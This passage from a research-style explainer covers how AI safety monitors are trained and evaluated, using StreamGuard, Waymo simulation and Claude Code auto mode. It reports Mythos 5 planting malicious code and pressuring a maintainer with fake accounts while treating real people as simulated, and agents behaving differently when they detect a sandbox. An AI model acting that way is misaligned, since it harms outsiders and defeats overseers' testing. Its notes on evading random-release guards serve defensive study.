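*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien et al., 2023) simulates a lender that retrains its model on the borrowers it approves. The initial training data contain no examples of people from one group who repaid, so the model rejects nearly everyone in that group, and the lender never collects the repayment data that would reveal the mistake. In one simulation, the model's AUC was 0.799 on approved borrowers but 0.679 across all applicants.

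In that simulation, the lender approved 0.4% of the group without any correction, compared with 65.5% when the model had no such gap. Approving a random 1% of rejected applicants raised the group's approval rate to 14.9%. Favouring applicants whom the model scored lowest raised it to 22.9%, because the group's initial scores were very low. A small amount of randomisation therefore corrected part of the error, even though the lender did not know which group was affected.

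Yang and colleagues proved that without randomisation, a mathematical guarantee on error includes a part that comes from the region below the lender's cut-off and never shrinks, however many loans the lender makes above it. They then simulated 8,000 initial applicants and 40,000 later ones. Approving a small share of those just below the cut-off made the guarantee worse, because dividing the data into more regions added uncertainty. The lender had to approve about 10% of them before the guarantee improved, and at about 20% it was nearly as good as when the lender approved them all. In the lending simulation, approving 1% was enough to help, but that test measured the lender's decisions, which can improve before anyone can guarantee the improvement.

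Yang and colleagues also consider limiting randomisation to a band just below the cut-off, since mistakes further down are more serious. A guard could similarly let through a few responses that score just above its threshold. This would do fairly little harm, but the developer would learn nothing about the responses with the highest scores.

With an AI agent, letting flagged runs continue can cause real harm. Suppose the monitor flags all 100 risky runs and the developer lets a random ten continue. About five will cause harm, and with weights of 10 the estimate will be about 5%. With so few runs, it could easily come out anywhere from 2% to 8%. If the harm is emailing a confidential customer file to a stranger, about five customers will lose their privacy to produce this rough estimate.

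Chien and colleagues point out that randomisation can be unethical even in lending, because a borrower who gets a loan by chance may default and be worse off, and that favouring people with low scores puts more of that burden on them. A borrower can turn the loan down, but the customers in the agent example have no say, and neither would the victims of an attack that a guard let through on purpose. Random release might be defensible for mild insults, which do limited damage, but not for instructions that could help someone make a pathogen more contagious.

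Attackers could also exploit a guard that lets through a random 1% of flagged requests. Someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer could make the random choice once per user and topic instead of once per attempt, but an attacker can open more accounts. Chien and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in lending, where people can apply to several banks.

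Their other remedy is to tell rejected applicants what to change to be approved, and then approve those who make the changes. In simulations where the changes really made people better borrowers, this cost less than randomisation. A guard can't safely do the same, because telling users how to change a blocked request so that it passes would show them how to get around the guard.

### Randomising the stopping point

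A developer can get much of the benefit without the harm by moving each run the monitor flags to a sandbox, a copy of the environment in which actions have no outside effect. Software could let the run continue there for a random number of steps. The developer sets the probability of each number of steps, so the weights are again known.

Running every flagged case to the end in this way could take a lot of computing and checking. Suppose the monitor flags 100 runs at step 5 of a task that can last 200 steps. Letting them all finish would take up to 19,500 extra steps, each of which would need checking for harm. If 90 randomly chosen runs continue for five steps and the other ten continue to the end, the total is at most 2,400 extra steps. All 100 runs then reach step 10, so harms up to step 10 need no extra weight. Later harms get a weight of 10, so the developer gets precise estimates of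 early harm but only rough estimates of late harm.

The draw must not depend on what the agent does in the sandbox. A reviewer who ended dull runs early would bring back the bias the draw was meant to remove. Davidov and colleagues set their sampling budgets before seeing any responses for the same reason.

The equivalent for a chatbot is to let the model keep writing for a random number of tokens after the guard stops showing text to the user. The extra text must stay hidden because it may contain the harm that the guard was meant to prevent.

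Varying the stopping point takes computing time and reviewers' attention but doesn't harm outsiders. However, the weights correct only for the choice of which runs continue, not for differences between the sandbox and the real environment. If an agent would email the file to a real stranger but notices that the sandbox's mail server is fake and stops, the estimate will be too low no matter how many runs the developer lets continue.

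## Can the missing continuations be generated safely?

Statistical corrections can estimate how many stopped runs would have caused harm, but they don't supply the harmful endings that a detector needs as examples. A developer can generate endings by having a language model finish a stopped response where no user will see it, or by letting an agent continue in a sandbox. Unlike weighting, this works even if a monitor stops every risky run. The generated endings are samples of what might have happened, so they are useful only if the model and its surroundings resemble the real ones.

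### Sixteen endings for each prefix

StreamGuard, the forecasting guard mentioned earlier, learns from generated endings. Kavumba and colleagues released it in April 2026 and made its training labels as follows:

1. They took a response to a harmful prompt and cut it off after some token.
2. Four models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) wrote four continuations each.
3. A judge, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, scored the 16 completed responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).
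4. The average of the 16 scores became the label for that prefix.

They repeated this at many positions in each response, then trained the guard to predict the label from the prompt and the prefix. If the prefix is "Reading your neighbour's post is illegal, but if you insist, start by" and 12 of the 16 continuations explain how to open the envelope, the label is 0.75. The methods described earlier would label this prefix either harmful, because of how one response ended, or safe, because it contains no instructions yet.

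The last token of each response is an exception because it keeps the dataset's label for the whole response. A response that a guard has cut off has no such label, but labelling every other position requires only the prompt and the prefix. The method should therefore also suit cut-off responses, although Kavumba and colleagues used finished responses from public datasets.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size.

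| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Unsafe responses missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Unsafe responses flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Harmless responses flagged, on a set chosen to look harmful | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 unsafe responses in the timing test, and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. But most of the 813 are unsafe from the first sentence, so the test hardly shows whether a guard can forecast harm. The two guards also have different base models and training data, so training one model on both kinds of label would better measure what the generated endings contribute.

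The judge limits what this method can teach. When it read finished responses, the judge had an average F1 of 83.6 on the same six sets, so StreamGuard came close to it while reading one token at a time. The judge's mistakes also pass into the labels. If p is the true share of harmful continuations, s the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the average label is

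s × p + f × (1 − p)

With p at 60%, s at 80% and f at 5%, the label averages 0.50 instead of 0.60. Sampling 16,000 continuations would not change that average. If the judge misses one kind of harm completely, a prefix that always leads to that harm gets a label of zero.

Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the highest of the 16 scores as the label. With that label, the guard missed only 3.8% of unsafe responses, but it flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones and its average F1 fell to 79.0. This is unsurprising because a prefix that leads to harm only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one harmful continuation in 16, which would give it a high label, whereas averaging keeps its label low.

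### Generators that refuse

The labels also depend on which models write the continuations.

| Source of the continuations | Unsafe responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B alone | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |
| All four models | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |

Kavumba and colleagues warn that generators that refuse too often will hide risk. That might explain why the guard trained on Qwen's continuations missed more harm, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals because the two models differ in many other ways.

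Refusals lower the label a prefix receives. Suppose that models which never refuse would continue the sentence about the neighbour's post harmfully 80% of the time, and that another generator breaks off and refuses in half of its runs, whatever it was about to write. Only 40% of that generator's continuations would be harmful, so a label based on them would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5, so a guard that learned this label would let the prefix through. If two of the four generators refused this often and the other two never did, the label would be 0.6.

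Models tend to refuse more often when a text states its aim openly, so refusals lower some labels more than others, and a developer can't correct for this just by lowering the threshold. Suppose a bluntly worded prefix would lead to harm 90% of the time without refusals, and the generator refuses in 80% of runs. Its label is 0.18. A prefix in coded language would lead to harm 60% of the time without refusals, and the generator refuses in 10% of runs, so its label is 0.54. A guard trained on these labels learns to rate the blunt prefix as the safer of the two.

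A low label is correct if the generator is also the model that the guard protects, since users of that model would get a refusal half the time. It is wrong if the guard protects a model that refuses less, or if an attacker has found a way to suppress the refusals. A developer who wants a guard for those last two cases needs at least some generators without refusal training. But using only such generators would cause false alarms, because some of them continue almost any opening harmfully.

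### What would have happened without the safety driver

Records from self-driving car tests have a similar gap. A trained operator behind the wheel takes over when a collision seems possible, so nobody sees whether the car would have avoided it alone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo fills this gap with simulation.

The simulation starts with the car's position and speed at the takeover. It runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data, then checks whether the simulated car's path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap doesn't prove that a collision would have happened. For example, the software might have slowed down for a pedestrian on the pavement, while the operator took over and kept driving. The car behind had no reason to brake, so its recorded path runs into the simulated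 car, but its driver would probably have braked if the car ahead had slowed down. In such cases, Waymo replaces the recorded path with one from a model of how people react, in which the driver brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

Schwall and colleagues applied this to 6.1 million miles of driving near Phoenix, nearly all of it with an operator on board. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. They counted 47 contacts in total, 18 actual and 29 simulated. A record of real outcomes alone would have left out more than half of the contacts, including five of the eight most serious, in which an airbag inflated or would have inflated.

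Some of the results depend heavily on assumptions about other drivers. In one simulated collision, late at night, a car in the wrong lane hit Waymo's vehicle head-on at 29 mph, even though the Waymo vehicle had stopped completely. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. The reaction model also gives only one response to each situation, while real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive.

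Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* that Waymo relies more on simulated outcomes before deployment and more on observed ones afterwards. In its first million miles without an operator, the company observed 20 contacts, with no reported injuries. The earlier data had about eight per million miles, including simulated contacts. The cars later ran newer software under different conditions, so the higher rate doesn't show that the simulations missed collisions.

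Language models are easier to restart than traffic because a developer can give the same model exactly the same prefix. The developer does have to use the same model, since a newer one would show only how the newer model behaves. Schwall and colleagues used the software version from the day of each takeover for a similar reason: newer versions incorporated what the company had learned from those events. Waymo's simulations last only a few seconds, whereas an agent that a monitor stops at step 5 might have continued for another 195 steps, with people and services responding along the way.

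### Resuming stopped agents

To resume an agent's run in a sandbox, a developer needs the full transcript and the files, databases and messages as they stood when the monitor intervened. The developer also needs substitutes for everything outside the sandbox, such as a fake mail server and a model that plays the customer.

Suppose the developer resumes all 80 runs that the monitor stopped in the earlier example. If the agent behaves as it would have done outside, about 40 of them cause harm. Adding the ten harms in the finished runs gives 50 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 5%.

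An agent that notices it is in a sandbox can make this estimate too low or too high. If it behaves well because it suspects a test, perhaps only 30 of the 80 runs will cause harm, and the estimate will be 4%. If it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real, 60 might, and the estimate will be 7%.

There is recent evidence of a model acting harmfully while treating its targets as simulated. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that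 the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated. A developer who discarded such runs as unrealistic before training a detector would remove the examples most like the original incident, in which the model reasoned the same way while attacking a real person. Good behaviour in a sandbox is weaker evidence, because the agent may have held back after noticing the test.

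When a run is stopped, its real ending never happens, so no one can compare it with the sandbox continuation. But a developer can resume finished runs from the middle in the sandbox and compare the results with what happened. If 5% of a group of runs caused harm in real use but only 2% do in the sandbox, the sandbox is changing the agent's behaviour or leaving out something that leads to harm. This check covers only the kinds of run that the monitor lets through, so the sandbox could still be unrealistic for the most dangerous runs.

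### Harmful examples written from scratch

A developer can also have a model write harmful examples without starting from a real prefix. Researchers usually choose models without refusal training for this, since safety-trained models are better suited to writing refusals like those in Aegis2. The value of these examples depends on whether a detector trained on them also recognises real harm.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes entirely on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them mostly on text written by people. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes conversations, which are often harmless, such as requests for medical advice. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would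 catch 430 of them and raise 990 false alarms. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%, so the task was hard for other methods too.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the same sources as the test data improved the probes. With 256 such examples, probes also trained on the synthetic data still did better than probes trained without it. A team with a few dozen confirmed incidents could therefore benefit from combining them with synthetic examples.

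When McKenzie and colleagues first used GPT-4o to generate synthetic examples, it relied on particular words to signal high stakes. To make the examples more useful, they had it invent varied situations before writing the messages, then removed examples in which such words still gave away the stakes. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped cases where its label was ambiguous or uncertain, so results on unfiltered traffic would probably be worse.

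Synthetic examples of one harm can also help a detector recognise a related one. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks, using a non-refusing model to write the harmful ones. This training improved the models' ability to spot dangerous actions in AI agent transcripts by 75% as much as training directly on agent transcripts did. The test transcripts came from a benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well the models would detect real incidents.

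When Martin and Roger showed a trained model similar conversations and asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes to the ones about cyberattacks. Further training on ordinary instructions mostly fixed this side effect.

Using different models to write the harmful and harmless examples can also mislead a detector. According to Feng and colleagues, developers often collect harmless responses from safety-trained models and harmful ones from models without such training. A detector might then learn to recognise each model's style instead of the harm. Having one model write both kinds of response would reduce this risk.

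*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026) compares real and synthetic text more directly. The researchers had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan and kept the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged. Language models' responses to the originals and the rewrites did not differ significantly. But the study tested how models respond to harmful text, and a detector could still react differently to the two. Keeping only flagged rewrites also removed any harmful ones that the moderation tool missed, which would be the most useful for training a better detector.

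### Do synthetic tests predict real performance?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of auto mode, which checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they take effect. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 95% confidence interval for the real cases is about 9% to 30%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

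The two sets cover different behaviour, which may explain much of the gap. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Synthetic data leaks probably involve less doubt about what the user wanted. The classifier follows written instructions and was not trained on the synthetic leaks, so the comparison is not evidence about synthetic training data. It does show that testing only on the synthetic set could have made a developer far too optimistic. The real set is also incomplete, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

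Inserting synthetic harm into real runs is a compromise between the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a safety company, added invented attacks to real coding runs. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment. The surrounding work is real, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising an artificial setting, although it might detect where the attack was inserted. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

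### The danger of making dangerous examples

Running dangerous cases can cause the harm that the detector is meant to prevent. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the July challenge with several models, including ten in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its usual practice, but has since stopped.

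Isolation can also fail by accident, as it did in the misconfigured tests where Claude broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation. AISI now argues that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. But the restrictions that make a sandbox safe, such as cutting off the internet, also make it less realistic and easier for an agent to recognise.

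Finishing stopped responses doesn't require giving a model tools, but it can produce a lot of dangerous text. Kavumba and colleagues got about the same results when they labelled only about every eighth position in a response. Even at that rate, a 300-token response needs about 600 continuations, so 1,000 such responses need about 600,000. If the responses are about making pathogens more contagious, the developer could end up with a large collection of instructions for it.

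The developer doesn't have to keep that collection. StreamGuard's training uses only the prompt, the prefix and the average score, so software could delete each continuation as soon as the judge has scored it. Developers can also reuse the scores to train other models. Kavumba and colleagues trained guards based on Gemma and Qwen with labels prepared for Llama, and a one-billion-parameter Gemma guard missed only 3.5% of unsafe responses in the timing test. One well-secured team could therefore generate the continuations and give other developers only the prefixes and scores.

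Deleting the continuations makes the judge's errors harder to find, because nobody can reread the text or score it again with a better judge. A developer could keep a small random sample under strict access controls for these checks. For the most dangerous subjects, even a sample might be too risky to keep, and the developer might decide not to generate the continuations at all. The detector would then have to learn about those subjects only from prefixes and milder examples.
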